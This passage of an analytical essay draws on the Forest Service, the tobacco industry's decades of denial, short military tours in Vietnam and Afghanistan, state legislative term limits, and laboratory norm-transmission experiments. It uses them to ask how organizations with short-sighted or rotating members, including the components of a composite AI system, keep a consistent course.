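Kaufman had warned of the dangers facing an organization so unified and so well adapted to its surroundings. In the 1960s and 1970s those surroundings changed, as more people wanted the national forests for recreation and wildlife and objected to large-scale logging. The Service responded to this criticism by giving recreation and wildlife more attention, but the larger changes came after Congress and the courts intervened.

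The National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 required agencies to analyse the environmental effects of proposed actions, involve the public and draw on several disciplines. The National Forest Management Act of 1976 added detailed planning requirements. Tipple and Wellman (1991) revisited Kaufman's study after thirty years and argued that environmental legislation and public involvement had opened the relatively closed system of the 1950s. Outsiders could now see the reasons for a decision and use them to challenge it in court.

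The laws also changed who worked for the Service, because foresters could not do all the required analysis. It hired wildlife biologists, hydrologists, archaeologists and economists, largely, Apple notes, because the 1969 Act forced it to. These specialists typically joined at about thirty, after graduate school, with loyalties to their own professions. Some challenged the foresters so persistently that colleagues called them "combatologists". At least at first, the Service did not mould them into foresters, which suggests that its earlier uniformity owed a lot to whom it hired and how young they were.

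A lawsuit changed selection more directly. In 1973 Gene Bernardi, a sociologist at the Service, sued after a supervisor passed her over to wait for a man. She won compensation, then joined other women in a class action covering California. In 1981 a court approved the resulting agreement, which required women to hold more than 43% of the Service's jobs in each category and grade in the state. The Reagan administration's opposition delayed progress, and a judge extended the terms. Kaufman had found that about 90% of rangers were white male foresters. In a more recent study, 40% of rangers had trained as foresters and over 30% were women.

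Changing the staff did not immediately change the agency's priorities. In a 1996 survey by Mohai and Jakes, which Apple summarizes, more than 70% of employees thought wildlife and fish, recreation or water should be the most important use of the forests, but the vast majority believed the agency still put timber first. One reason is that Congress set timber sales through the annual budget, whatever employees thought. Twight and Lyden had argued in 1988 that the promotion system and the training in loyalty had barely changed since Kaufman's day. Studies of the agency's actions, published in 1995, found more evidence of change.

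I think reform worked by changing selection and rules together. The new recruits needed the new rules to have much power, and if they hadn't been hired, foresters would have been left to interpret those rules. But we can't separate these effects from each other, or from the change in public opinion that produced both changes, with the evidence available. Kaufman's original study has a similar limit, because it covered five districts of a successful agency and so can't show which of the agency's devices was indispensable. In *Let's Look Again*, a reply to a later critic, he stressed that he had set out to describe how policy became action in the field, and had examined only one of the agency's functions.

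### Short postings, long careers

A more serious problem for the comparison with short-sighted components is that the rangers had short postings but were career employees. Several of the devices Kaufman describes depend on this. A successor's discovery of an old favour, or a bad efficiency rating, matters only if the ranger concerned still works for the Service and wants promotion. A ranger who left after his first move could not become attached to the Service over a series of moves. Officers on one-year military tours also have careers to protect. But if a component of a composite AI ends with its task, it has no later posting that a bad report could affect.

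The manual depends much less on a long career. A newcomer who doesn't care about next year can still look up a case and follow the steps, if he is willing. Inspections can also influence him if they come soon enough. The short-term firefighters are therefore a closer parallel to the short-sighted parts of an AI system than the rangers are, and the 1935 conference expected a fixed rule to guide them better than their own judgement would. But career officers wrote that rule, found the money for it and made the crews follow it.

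## Cigarette companies and the incentives of each successive executive

The Forest Service could influence a ranger through the career he still had ahead of him. A job's incentives can also influence someone who will soon leave it and doesn't care what happens afterwards. The American cigarette companies are a possible example. From 1954 until the late 1990s, as their chief executives changed, they publicly disputed that smoking causes disease, even though people inside the companies privately recognized the evidence.

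### Half a century of denial

By late 1953, researchers had published at least five population studies that linked smoking with lung cancer, and that December another team reported that cigarette tar caused tumours on the skin of mice. On 14 December the heads of most of the big American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to agree on a response. Liggett & Myers stayed out, but the others hired the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton. On 4 January 1954 they ran an advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. They told readers that there was no proof that smoking caused lung cancer and that they believed their products were not harmful, and they promised to fund research through a new body, the Tobacco Industry Research Committee.

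The committee later became the Council for Tobacco Research. In 1958 the companies also set up the Tobacco Institute to lobby and speak for them. The US Surgeon General's 1964 report concluded that smoking causes lung cancer, but the companies did not change their public position. In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told a congressional subcommittee under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. None of them was running a company when the Frank Statement appeared.

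The US government sued the cigarette companies in 1999 under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a law against organized crime that also covers groups engaged in a pattern of fraud. Judge Gladys Kessler heard the case in Washington without a jury. The trial lasted about nine months, and 84 witnesses testified in court, according to a passage of her judgment in Discover's *Seven Days to Go*. Kessler (2006), in *U.S. v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, concluded that the companies had carried out a scheme to defraud consumers in most of the areas the government alleged. She found that they had recognized the need for concerted action by 1953, and that before 1964 they privately recognized the growing evidence that smoking harms health. She made over 4,000 factual findings, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2016).

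On appeal, the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability, which rested on 108 acts of mail and wire fraud (*United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc*, 2009). It ordered the research council and the Tobacco Institute dismissed from the case because an earlier settlement had already dissolved both.

### Who moved on and who stayed

Not all of the executives had short terms. At Philip Morris, Joseph Cullman was chief executive from 1957 to 1978, nearly half the period of denial. George Weissman, Hamish Maxwell, Michael Miles and Geoffrey Bible then held the job until 2002, for an average of six years each. Most of them had worked for the company for many years before they led it. The exception was Miles, who came from Kraft, a food company that Philip Morris had bought. He led the parent company when the head of its American cigarette business testified in 1994.

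The trade bodies changed more slowly. The research council and its predecessor lasted more than forty years, and the geneticist Clarence Cook Little was their scientific director from 1954 to 1971. The Tobacco Institute also passed on its side of the argument directly, by teaching it to people in the industry in a course called the "College of Tobacco Knowledge".

Lawyers provided much of the continuity. *In Tobacco Conspiracy, Lawyers Were Key* (2006), a blog post on the ruling, reproduces one of Kessler's harshest passages. She found that lawyers devised national and international strategy, told scientists what research they should and should not do, and vetted scientific papers before release. She also found that they identified friendly scientific witnesses, paid them enormous fees and often hid their connection with the industry. The lawyers carried out document destruction policies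 and made baseless claims that other documents were confidential.

The U.S. Department of Justice (2003) had alleged that lawyers recommended which of the research council's "special projects" to approve, and that reports on the projects went to the Committee of Counsel, a group of the companies' senior lawyers. Kessler devoted separate sections of her judgment to these projects and to the special accounts through which lawyers paid for research. In *Tobacco industry lawyers as “disease vectors”*, Guardino and Daynard (2007) searched once-secret internal industry documents to examine the lawyers' part in the companies' frequent failure to do safety research, or to share the results when they did.

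Individual lawyers also changed jobs. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's case archive for *United States v Philip Morris*, Nicholas Cannar headed the legal department of British American Tobacco's operating company from 1985 to 1991, then directed legal services at its Australian subsidiary from 1996 to 1999. But a new chief executive who wanted to know what he could safely say about cancer could still consult a committee, a set of files and experienced advisers.

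### A bill that grows with every term

A simple model shows how the denial could have continued even if no executive stayed long. Suppose each chief executive serves one term and counts only the costs he bears during it. Staying silent costs him 1 in lobbying and legal fees. It also adds 3 to the bill the company will face if it ever tells the truth, because more smokers will be able to complain that it misled them. Admitting the truth costs the executive who does it 10 plus the accumulated bill, but his successors then pay no such fees and inherit no bill.

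| Executive | Cost to him of silence | Cost to him of admission |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 10 |
| 2nd | 1 | 13 |
| 3rd | 1 | 16 |
| 11th | 1 | 40 |

Every executive stays silent, even if nobody orders him to and he doesn't care about the company's past or future. But admitting the truth becomes more expensive each term. If the eleventh executive admits it, ten terms of silence will have cost 10 and the admission 40, for a total of 50. The first executive could have admitted it for 10. An executive who expected to lead the company for all eleven terms, and knew the truth would come out at the end, would have admitted it at the start.

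Because this growing-bill model works with fully myopic holders, it could in principle apply to the components of a composite AI. An outsider who wants a reversal has to change the costs that arise within a single term. To get the third executive to choose admission, a regulator would have to make silence cost him more than 16 or cover more than 15 of the cost of admission. For the eleventh, the figures are 40 and 39. Forgiving the accumulated bill would bring the cost of admission back to 10, a large reduction but not enough by itself.

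The model simplifies an executive's position a good deal. A company pays most of its own legal damages, while the executive stands to lose his job, his bonus and part of his shareholding, so his personal loss has a limit. Even so, he will stay silent as long as he expects admission to hurt him more during his own term than silence would.

*DOJ's RICO Win Against Tobacco* (2009) quotes Kessler's finding that different companies acted at different times over about fifty years to maintain their public positions and protect themselves from health claims. This finding is close to the model, and it describes a series of defensive choices as well as a shared plan.

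Two later events also roughly fit the model. In 1997 Liggett, under its controlling owner Bennett LeBow, settled with a group of states and publicly acknowledged that smoking causes disease. According to CancerNetwork's *Big Tobacco Conspired to Lie About Smoking Risks*, Kessler found that Liggett had withdrawn from the conspiracy that year and helped officials investigate the industry. She left the company out of her remedies order. With only 2.4% of the market, Liggett had fewer sales to lose than its rivals, and the settlement made its legal costs easier to predict.

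The larger companies reached their main settlement with the states in November 1998. Eleven months later, Philip Morris acknowledged on its website that there was an overwhelming medical consensus that smoking causes lung cancer. The timing is consistent with the settlement having fixed part of the company's liability, which should make admission less expensive. But lawsuits had also made many internal documents public by then, which made denial less useful. The change was also incomplete. According to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of *United States v. Philip Morris USA, et al* (2006), Judge Kessler found the companies reasonably likely to continue violating RICO and ordered them to publish corrections about the dangers of smoking.

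The model explains why nobody stopped, but it is much less helpful in explaining how the companies came to build a research council, a lobbying body and a system for finding witnesses. Somebody had to plan those, and several people did so together at the 1953 meeting.

### Juniors who work so that seniors can rest

Economists have also studied organizations whose members look ahead only as far as their own departure. Cooperation is hard to sustain when everybody knows which period will be the last. Nobody can reward or punish a colleague after that period, so nobody has a selfish reason to help during it. Members in the period before then have no future help to lose, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier period. In *Cooperation in Ongoing Organizations*, Cremer (1986) showed that an organization without a fixed end can avoid this problem, even though each member serves for a finite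 time, because the members' terms overlap.

Suppose every member serves two periods, first as a junior and then as a senior, and one of each is always present. A member who makes an effort loses 3, and each of the two members gains 2. The total benefit is 4, but the member who makes the effort has a net loss of 1. Seniors won't make the effort because they are about to leave. The organization adopts a rule that juniors work and seniors rest. A junior who obeys loses 1 now and gains 2 next period, when her own junior works for her.

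If she shirks, she gets 0 now and 0 in the next period, because the next junior refuses to help her. If she gives the next period a weight of w, obeying is worth −1 + 2w to her, so she obeys if w is at least one half. At a weight of 0.8, she expects 0.6 from obeying and will work. At 0.4, she expects −0.2 and will shirk. A myopic member, whose w is zero, counts only the loss of 1, and if all the members are myopic, the arrangement collapses.

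The next junior also needs a reason to carry out the punishment, and she has one. Refusing to help a shirker is not an offence under the rule, so she saves 1 by refusing and will still get help when she is senior. But her successor must know why she didn't work.

This can go wrong if the log lists only who worked. Suppose Ana shirks and Ben, the next junior, follows the rule and refuses to help her. When Cara arrives, she can see only that Ben did no work, so she will treat him as a shirker. Ben can foresee this, so if he cares enough about the next period, he will help Ana to protect himself. Ana then gets away with shirking, and if she can predict Ben's choice, she has no reason to work. The log must therefore also record that Ben refused because Ana had shirked without an excuse.

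*Organizations and Overlapping Generations Games* (Lagunoff and Matsui, 2001) models organizations in which newcomers have not witnessed anything that happened before they arrived, so the model has to account for memory and communication between generations. A member who has shirked has a motive to lie about it to her successor, which is one reason an organization might want records that members cannot secretly rewrite.

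Cremer found that giving the youngest workers the most arduous tasks, as in the example, can be optimal. Dickson and Shepsle, in *Working and Shirking*, call the corresponding arrangement a "seniority equilibrium". When members don't discount the future, every arrangement of the main alternative type can be replaced by a seniority equilibrium that gives some members better prospects and none worse. Salant (1991) studied games with the same structure in *A repeated game with finitely lived overlapping generations of players*.

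Kandori (1992), in *Repeated Games Played by Overlapping Generations of Players*, proved a much more general result, a version of game theory's folk theorem. Overlapping members can come close to sustaining any mutually beneficial outcome if they stay long enough and overlap for long enough. This is encouraging for anyone who wants cooperation, but the theorem allows so many outcomes that it's less useful for predicting what a particular organization will do.

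Researchers also disagree about whether members would accept such arrangements. When the junior-senior scheme begins, the first senior gets 2 without ever having worked. Every later junior is tempted to seek the same deal. She could refuse to work, announce that the organization will start afresh with the next newcomer, and collect 2 next period. Prescott and Ríos-Rull (2000), in *On the Equilibrium Concept for Overlapping Generations Organizations*, argue that rational members must expect any later generation to do as well as the founders did in the same situation, and that the usual equilibrium concepts do not require this. Under their alternative, members still do much better than they would alone, but not as well as they possibly could. If they are right, a record of past behaviour is useful only if newcomers accept that it still binds them.

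Growing liability explains the cigarette companies' behavior better than the seniority model does. A retired executive benefits when his successor stays silent, since an admission would expose him to blame. But silence was already in the successor's own interest, so nobody had to threaten him with losing protection later. The seniority model seems to fit the Forest Service better, where junior foresters put up with repeated moves in an agency that promoted from within.

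### A name that outlives its owners

In "Corporate Culture and Economic Theory" (1990), the economist David Kreps suggested that a firm can have a reputation that outlasts everyone who works there. Customers often have to trust a supplier before they can see what they're getting. An individual supplier about to retire would be tempted to cheat them. But if he owns a firm with a good name, he can sell the name when he leaves, and cheating would lower its price.

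Suppose an owner pays 8 for a respected name, runs the firm for one year and then sells it. Honest service earns 10, while cheating earns 15. If he stays honest, the next owner pays 8 for the name, so he ends up with 10 + 8 − 8 = 10. If he cheats, the name becomes worthless, and he ends up with 15 − 8 = 7. He therefore stays honest even though he gives no weight to anything after the sale, because the sale price gives him part of the name's future value within his year. A myopic owner can thus protect a long-lived reputation, which a myopic member of the seniority scheme would not do.

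This depends on some demanding conditions. Buyers and customers must be able to find out how the previous owner behaved, each owner must sell before he stops caring, and each buyer must expect to find another buyer later. If everyone knows who the last owner will be, nobody will buy the name from him, so he may as well cheat. Customers then won't trust him, which makes the name worthless to him. The owner before him therefore can't sell it either, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier owner.

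A cigarette company's name was also valuable, and a company can benefit from a reputation for toughness as well as one for honesty. For decades the companies fought smokers' lawsuits and refused to settle, so a lawyer deciding whether to take a smoker's case would expect years of expensive litigation. One generous settlement might have weakened that expectation and attracted hundreds of new claims. Kreps's argument applies to this reputation too, which gave each executive a reason to preserve a policy he might not have helped choose. The companies' obligations also lasted after executives left, because a court can hold a company responsible for a retired executive's statements.

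### Other explanations of the denial

The growing-bill model assumes that an early admission would have been better for the company in the long run, but its shareholders might have disagreed. Smokers and public health programs bore much of the harm, while the companies kept selling cigarettes. The Nation's *Big Tobacco and the Historians* puts the 1998 settlement with the states at $246 billion, including separate deals with four states outside the main agreement. The companies could spread this enormous sum over many years and raise their prices.

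The companies also avoided paying $280 billion in past profits. The government had sought that sum, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*, until an appeals court ruled that a civil RICO case could prevent future fraud but not punish past wrongdoing. FindLaw's *A Judge Accepts a Claim Paralleling the Mafia and the Tobacco Industry* reports that tobacco shares reached new highs after Kessler's ruling. Those highs show that investors had feared worse, not that fifty years of denial had been profitable overall. If denial was profitable, though, an owner with a very long horizon would have chosen it too, and the executives' short terms would explain little. Liggett's owner was the first to break with the rest of the industry, but Liggett was too small to be a good guide to what the owners of Philip Morris should have wanted.

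Kessler explained the companies' conduct as a deliberate conspiracy, and there is strong evidence for that explanation. The companies' *Corrected Post-Trial Brief of Joint Defendants* (2005) argued that the government had failed to satisfy specific requirements of the RICO law, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the companies said their conduct had sometimes been questionable but never fraudulent. The appeal judges upheld Kessler's central findings. They explained that a company acts and intends only through its employees, so a court must examine the state of mind of the particular people who made, ordered or approved a false statement. The court can infer what those people knew from circumstances, including a pattern in the company's own research.

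This makes it hard to describe the denial as merely the result of many innocent decisions, but it doesn't rule out the incentive explanation. A plan explains how the companies came to coordinate in 1953, and incentives help explain why people who had not attended that meeting continued the plan decades later. An executive can know that a statement is false and still repeat it mainly because telling the truth would cost the company money that year.

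The conspiracy reading also explains active resistance. Besides keeping quiet, the lawyers shielded documents from the people trying to hold the companies to account. Obstruction continued even during the government's case. In 2004 Kessler found that eleven top Philip Morris executives and officers had violated her order to preserve documents, and she fined the company $2.75 million.

The most serious problem with using this case as evidence about short-sighted members is that some executives were long-serving insiders. Cullman led Philip Morris for 21 years and could expect to face the later consequences of his early statements. If the bill really grew as it does in the model, he had more reason than a six-year executive to settle it early, yet he did not. Perhaps he expected that the company would never have to pay. Miles is a small test of the opposite kind. He came from another industry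 and left after three years without ending the denial. He had little personal history to defend, which suggests that the incentive came with the job, but the executives and lawyers around him had spent much of their careers defending the old position.

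## Short military tours and term-limited legislatures

Michael Miles's brief tenure at Philip Morris raises the question of what happens when an organization shortens its members' terms. The organization might lose its direction, or the people and rules that remain might gain more control over it. Two American wars provide some evidence, because most of the Americans who served in them went home within about a year. State legislatures provide better evidence, because researchers can compare states that limited legislators' terms in the 1990s with states that did not.

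### Twelve months in Vietnam

Robert Komer worked on the Vietnam War from 1966 to 1968, in Washington and in the field. In *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing* (1972), a study for the research organization RAND, he asked why the United States had achieved so little with almost 550,000 troops at the peak and more than $150 billion. He thought senior officials had recognized early that they faced a largely political insurgency, but the army and the civilian agencies kept doing what they already knew how to do.

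The twelve-month tour in Vietnam came from a peacetime rule that shared out fairly the time soldiers spent away from their families. In October 1961 the Defense Secretary's office apparently tried to lengthen tours for advisers serving without their families from twelve months to eighteen, but the Army objected on grounds of fairness and won. When draftees began to go to Vietnam, politics and morale became further reasons to keep the tour short. The armed services also wanted as many career officers as possible to gain combat experience, so most combat commands lasted six months.

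Suppose an adviser needs four months to learn his district, and new advisers arrive evenly through the year. With twelve-month tours, a third of the advisers are still learning at any given time. Among commanders who learn at the same speed but stay only six months, the share is two-thirds. Komer quotes John Paul Vann, one of the earliest American advisers, who said that the United States did not have twelve years' experience in Vietnam but "one year's experience twelve times over". Komer also says that people went home almost as soon as they had learned their jobs, which especially damaged intelligence work and the advising of South Vietnamese forces.

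The army's way of fighting lasted much longer than its soldiers' tours. The army had trained and equipped its forces mainly to fight the Soviet army in Central Europe, and in Vietnam it relied on attrition, which meant killing enemy soldiers faster than they could be replaced. By November 1966 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was telling the president that the enemy was apparently replacing its losses. The American command later accepted that enemy strength had grown by 42,000 that year. In May 1967 analysts in McNamara's department concluded from a study of small-unit engagements that the number of American troops had little effect on the enemy's rate of loss, because enemy units could avoid battle when they chose.

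These findings led the president to approve much smaller troop increases than the generals wanted. But no new directive on strategy went to the field, and American forces kept pursuing attrition. In the 1968 fiscal year, the United States spent almost $14 billion on bombing and offensive operations, and $850 million on pacification (securing villages and winning over the people in them), economic development and repairing war damage.

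### What officers had to gain

Officers had personal reasons to continue with these methods. Komer says the services lacked good information about results, so they judged artillery and air commanders largely by how much ammunition they fired or how many missions they flew. For the ground war, they counted bodies and captured weapons. A commander could raise these numbers within six months, but gaining a district's trust would probably take longer than his command lasted. An officer who argued for a different policy could expect a worse report and slower promotion, according to Alain Enthoven and Wayne Smith, two Pentagon analysts whom Komer quotes. Commanding American units was the way to get ahead, so ambitious officers preferred it, and advisory jobs tended to go to less qualified men.

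These were role incentives, as described earlier, and they affected officers whether they were thinking in the short or long term. An officer who thought only of his current command wanted high numbers, and so did one who hoped to be a general in fifteen years. The second officer, like the Forest Service's rangers, had a short posting within a long career. The army rewarded conventional soldiering over that career, which helps explain why the old methods survived. Knowledge of Vietnam did not accumulate, partly because tours were short.

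Some people made choices that were bad for the war because they were planning well beyond it. The Navy and Air Force preferred to use expensive Phantom jets in Vietnam where propeller-driven aircraft could have done the work, because this got them more Phantoms. An air force planning for a possible war with the Soviet Union had a good reason to want them. The services were pursuing a long-term goal, but not the one the government had sent them to Vietnam to achieve.

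### Afghanistan, where the approach kept changing

Congress created the office of the Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR) in 2008 to monitor the American rebuilding effort. Its head, John Sopko, told Congress that most military, embassy and civilian staff left after a year or less, and that their replacements arrived knowing little or nothing about what their predecessors had done. Sopko (2020) called this the "annual lobotomy". In a speech at the Army War College, SIGAR (2018) had already connected it with Vann's remark about Vietnam.

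The office's main retrospective, SIGAR's *What We Need to Learn* (2021), came out the month the Afghan government fell. It draws on 760 interviews, according to TRENDS Research, a research institute. CBS News' *20-year U.S. effort in Afghanistan "marked by many failures"* summarizes its conclusion that over $145 billion of reconstruction spending had produced minimal progress. The United States lacked a clear strategy, and changes in the mission forced agencies to adopt new goals.

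An official with a one-year posting and a large budget also has a reason to spend quickly. When she leaves, she can show how much money she has committed, but nobody can know whether the clinic she paid for will still have a doctor in five years. Oversight of the spending might restrain her, but SIGAR's *Staffing the Mission* (2024) reports that there were often too few staff to provide it.

Rotation seems to have produced less continuity in Afghanistan than in Vietnam. Sopko told reporters that, without a multiyear plan designed by experts, the American approach to building up Afghan security forces often changed with each rotation of personnel (The Washington Times, 2019). In Vietnam, each new officer arrived with a doctrine that the army had developed over decades and would still reward him for following when he got home. Reconstruction officials in Afghanistan had no equally settled doctrine.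 Continuity has to come from something newcomers bring with them or find when they arrive, since shortening terms does not create it by itself.

The personnel system did last. Officials failed to fix staffing in two decades, although almost everyone who had worked in Afghanistan and spoke to SIGAR about its staffing report considered staffing one of the most critical problems. Rotation explains the loss of local knowledge better than it explains the failure to lengthen tours, since people who knew about the problem with short tours kept telling their superiors. SIGAR's recommendations, including a database of qualified people and a shared doctrine for assisting foreign security forces, would preserve more knowledge as people rotated out.

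### Other reasons the wars failed

Both wars might have been lost even if everyone had stayed for five years. Komer thinks the incapacity of the South Vietnamese government may have been the greatest obstacle. The enemy also had sanctuaries across the border and a supply of recruits from the North. A force that learned faster would have faced the same difficulties, so the outcome of the war is weak evidence about the effect of short tours.

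The claim that short tours slowed learning is more modest, but other explanations are possible here too. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, developed the attrition strategy in 1965 and 1966 and was still describing the war to the president in those terms in April 1967. He had served well beyond the usual year. McNamara was in office even longer, and he had the critical analyses. At least some of the people who could have changed the strategy therefore knew a good deal about its failure and had time to act.

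Two examples from the war also suggest that an organization can learn despite turnover when somebody sets up a lasting body to do it. Air force analysts studied their tactics much more systematically than the ground forces did, and made many improvements, although twelve-month tours were the norm throughout the services. In 1967 the Americans built a joint civilian and military organization to support pacification, which collected far better information about the countryside. Even with such a body, one-year staff would still have to relearn much of the work.

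Komer also had a personal stake in the question, since he had pressed for pacification himself. He admits that it is hard to be objective about a performance that was partly his own. His account is most persuasive where he quotes documents from the time, such as the 1967 analysis of enemy losses. We can't learn from it how the army would have behaved with longer tours, because it doesn't compare the army with one that had them.

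### The states that limited their legislators

American state legislatures come closer to providing that comparison. *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures and Their Applicability to the Executive Branch* (Niemi and Rulison, 2011) reviews the research and describes the states as a natural experiment of sorts. Between 1990 and 1994, twenty-one states adopted legislative term limits. Courts or legislatures later removed the limits in six, leaving fifteen states with limits and thirty-five without. The limits range from six to twelve years, most commonly eight, and in nine states a member can sit out for a few years and then run again.

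Term limits greatly increased turnover in some places. Across all states, the average share of new members after an election had fallen from over 50% in the 1930s to less than 25% in the 1980s. In Michigan, newcomers made up 60% of the lower house in 1998 and 84% of the upper house a few years later, but many of the new senators were less inexperienced than the second figure suggests because they had served in the lower house.

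Term limits shorten service in one chamber, but politicians still plan long careers. Supporters had hoped to replace career politicians with ordinary citizens who would serve briefly and go home, but the new members had at least as much experience of elected office as their counterparts elsewhere and were more likely to run for another position. In states with limits of six to eight years, moves from the lower house to the upper house rose by 150% between 1994 and 2002. Ambitious outsiders also planned ahead, often waiting for a seat to fall vacant instead of challenging the incumbent. Research on Michigan and California found no significant increase in electoral competition.

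Term limits do appear to have made legislators less able to direct what government does. When a highway agency asks for money for a bridge, a member who has sat on the transport committee for sixteen years may remember that the agency asked for money for the same bridge eight years ago and spent it on something else. A first-term member would have to learn this from an old file or a colleague. If he asks the agency, he depends on the people he is supposed to supervise.

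Term limits also give legislators less time to benefit from learning or from pleasing voters. Legislators who cannot seek re-election sponsor fewer bills, do less committee work and miss more votes than they did in earlier terms. This resembles the final-period problem in Cremer's model of overlapping members, although politicians who hope to win a different office still have a reason to impress people.

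### Who gained influence

The evidence that influence moved to the executive branch is fairly strong. Carey, Niemi and colleagues (2006), in *The Effects of Term Limits on State Legislatures*, surveyed legislators in all fifty states in 2002 and compared those in states with term limits to those in states without. They found that term limits increased the power of governors and the bureaucracy over legislation, and weakened majority party leaders and committee chairs. The limits had almost no effect on what types of people served.

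A larger project, which Kurtz, Cain and Niemi published as *Institutional Change in American Politics* (2007), added interviews, detailed state studies, and surveys of staff, lobbyists, reporters and other close observers. The observers also thought that governors and civil servants had gained influence. The project's researchers found that term-limited legislators oversaw government agencies less, largely because they lacked experience. Thad Kousser and John Straayer examined budget records for the project, so their findings do not depend only on what people said about influence. They found that the legislatures had lost significant independence in setting the budget.

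Kousser reached a compatible conclusion in a separate book, using data from all fifty states, legislative records from six, and more than a hundred interviews. States had spent decades giving legislators better staff and more time to do the job, and he found that term limits reduced whatever this earlier reform had increased.

However, *Limiting More Than Terms?* (Hardwick, 2024), which surveyed the heads of state agencies, found that term limits made no difference to how often legislators and bureaucrats dealt with each other. This counts against the idea that legislators withdrew and left the agencies to themselves. It doesn't directly contradict the other findings, since two officials can meet as often as before while one depends more on the other's information. The Cato Institute, which supports term limits, also disputes that bureaucrats, lobbyists or legislative staff filled the gap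 in experience.

Governors do not fit easily with the idea that influence goes to whoever stays longest. According to Niemi and Rulison, nearly three-quarters of states also limit governors' consecutive terms, usually to two, so a governor may serve no longer than a legislator with an eight-year limit. But the governor has a full-time job and a large staff, and does not have to persuade a hundred colleagues before acting. The agencies below the governor also keep their experienced officials. The governor's gain in influence therefore depends on the experience retained across the executive branch, as well as on how easily one person can make a decision.

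The evidence about legislative staff is much weaker. In an earlier survey-based book, Carey, Niemi and Powell concluded that power had moved towards governors "and possibly legislative staffers". Legislatures with limits tended to hire more experienced staff. In California, bills became broader and more complex after limits took effect, perhaps because new members relied on staff to draft them. But *The Limits of Limits*, a Wilson Quarterly digest of two articles from early 2006, reports little evidence that staff had become more powerful. Staff usually need a legislator to act on their advice, and under term limits that legislator will soon leave.

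Term limits seem to have made lobbyists' knowledge more valuable but their friendships with legislators less so. Apollonio and La Raja (2006) describe earlier studies in which power moved to interest groups as well as to the executive. New legislators need information that experienced lobbyists can supply. But a lobbyist who has spent ten years befriending a committee chair loses that connection when the chair has to leave, and must then introduce himself to newcomers, many of whom distrust lobbyists. The Cato Institute reports that lobbyists in Maine, Michigan and Ohio disliked having to build relationships from scratch.

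Long service therefore mainly benefits people or offices that hold something newcomers need and cannot easily get elsewhere. Civil servants have knowledge that new legislators need, and it remains useful after a legislator leaves. The Forest Service's headquarters gained from its rangers' transfers partly because it kept the manual and the power to promote. Stored files and coordinating programs might have a similar advantage over the short-lived components of an AI system. In Afghanistan, by contrast, no plan or body of knowledge was strong enough to guide each new group, so the direction changed as groups rotated.

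### Whether the states already differed

States did not adopt term limits at random. Voters imposed most of them through ballot initiatives, which many states do not allow. *Out with the Old, In with the Republicans*, which follows state legislatures from 1992 to 2018, describes the campaign for limits as a Republican strategy. Voters may also have been more willing to limit a legislature they already considered weak or self-serving. If governors in the states that adopted limits were unusually powerful before the 1990s, a survey in 2002 would show powerful governors there even if the limits had changed nothing.

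Asking observers how their legislature had changed over the previous decade helps with this problem, because it compares each state with its own past. But people who dislike term limits may blame them for any decline they notice. The larger project's sponsors also had an institutional interest. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report Chronicles Downside of Term Limits* (2006), which covered the project's early results, identified them as three groups serving state lawmakers. Their staff worked with nearly a dozen political scientists, which is some reassurance. The budget records are also less open to this kind of bias.

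Economists and political scientists can also adjust for earlier differences statistically. Suppose spending grew by 10% in the states that adopted limits and by 8% in the others over the same years. The difference-in-differences estimate of the limits' effect is the extra 2 percentage points, so it does not matter if the adopting states spent more to begin with. This estimate assumes that spending in both groups would have grown at the same rate without the reform. The synthetic control method is meant to make that assumption more plausible by combining states without limits into a weighted average that matches an adopting state's earlier record. For instance, 60% of one state's spending plus 40% of another's might match Michigan's spending until the limits began.

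Keele, Malhotra and McCubbins (2013), in *Do Term Limits Restrain State Fiscal Policy?*, used both methods and found little evidence that limits had restrained state taxing and spending. This fits the broader finding in Niemi and Rulison's review that term-limited legislatures make policy more chaotically but do not clearly produce different or worse laws. New members also tend to share the ideology of the people they replace. So the governor may have more say in a budget whose size hardly changes. Statistical studies of spending and comparisons of laws do not directly measure who had influence, so the main evidence for a shift of influence to the executive is still the surveys and the budget records. These agree well enough to make the shift likely, but prior differences between the states could account for part of it.

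## Laboratory groups whose members are replaced one by one

The states that adopted term limits may already have differed from the others. A laboratory experiment avoids this problem because the experimenter can decide what a group's first members do and then replace them on a schedule. Robert Jacobs and Donald Campbell did this in 1961 with an optical illusion in which a stationary point of light in a dark room seems to move. The movement is imaginary and cannot be measured, so people who estimate it aloud in a group rely heavily on what the others say.

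### An exaggeration that fades

Jacobs and Campbell put confederates in small groups to pose as ordinary participants and say that the light moved 15 or 16 inches. Groups without confederates said about 4 inches. After each round of estimates, a newcomer replaced one member, so real participants gradually took the place of the confederates and then of one another. The newcomers accepted part of the exaggeration and passed some of it on, and traces lasted for several generations after the last confederate left. But in *Norm change over subject generations*, MacNeil and Sherif describe a sharp decline towards the natural estimate in every version of the experiment.

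Jacobs and Campbell had thought that their strongest version, with three confederates to one real participant, might create a tradition that lasted undiminished. That tradition declined too, and the number of confederates made little clear difference. They suggested that each newcomer estimates a little lower than the people he learns from, because what he sees also affects his answer, and then teaches the lower figure to the next newcomer.

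This can erase a practice quickly. Suppose the confederates say 16 inches and the natural estimate is 4, so the planted excess is 12 inches. If each generation keeps 70% of the excess, it falls to 8.4 inches, then 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 and 2.0, so after five generations the group says about 6 inches. After fourteen generations, roughly the number of three-year ranger postings during the 10 a.m. rule, less than a tenth of an inch of the excess would remain.

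A practice that people copy imperfectly can last only if something restores it. Suppose each generation keeps 70% of a 12-inch exaggeration, and a supervisor's corrections add back 3.6 inches. The exaggeration then stays at 12 inches for as long as the corrections continue. If the corrections added only 1.8 inches, it would settle at 6 inches. The Forest Service had several ways of making such corrections, including its manual and inspections.

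MacNeil and Sherif suspected that Jacobs and Campbell's planted estimate was too strange to be a fair test. It was far from what people saw, and the confederates varied it unusually little. In MacNeil and Sherif's own experiment, each group began with three confederates and one high school student. The confederates' estimates spanned about 7 inches, centred on 12 inches in some groups and 18 in others. The average estimates after the last confederate left were as follows:

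| Generation without confederates | Groups taught 12 inches | Groups taught 18 inches |
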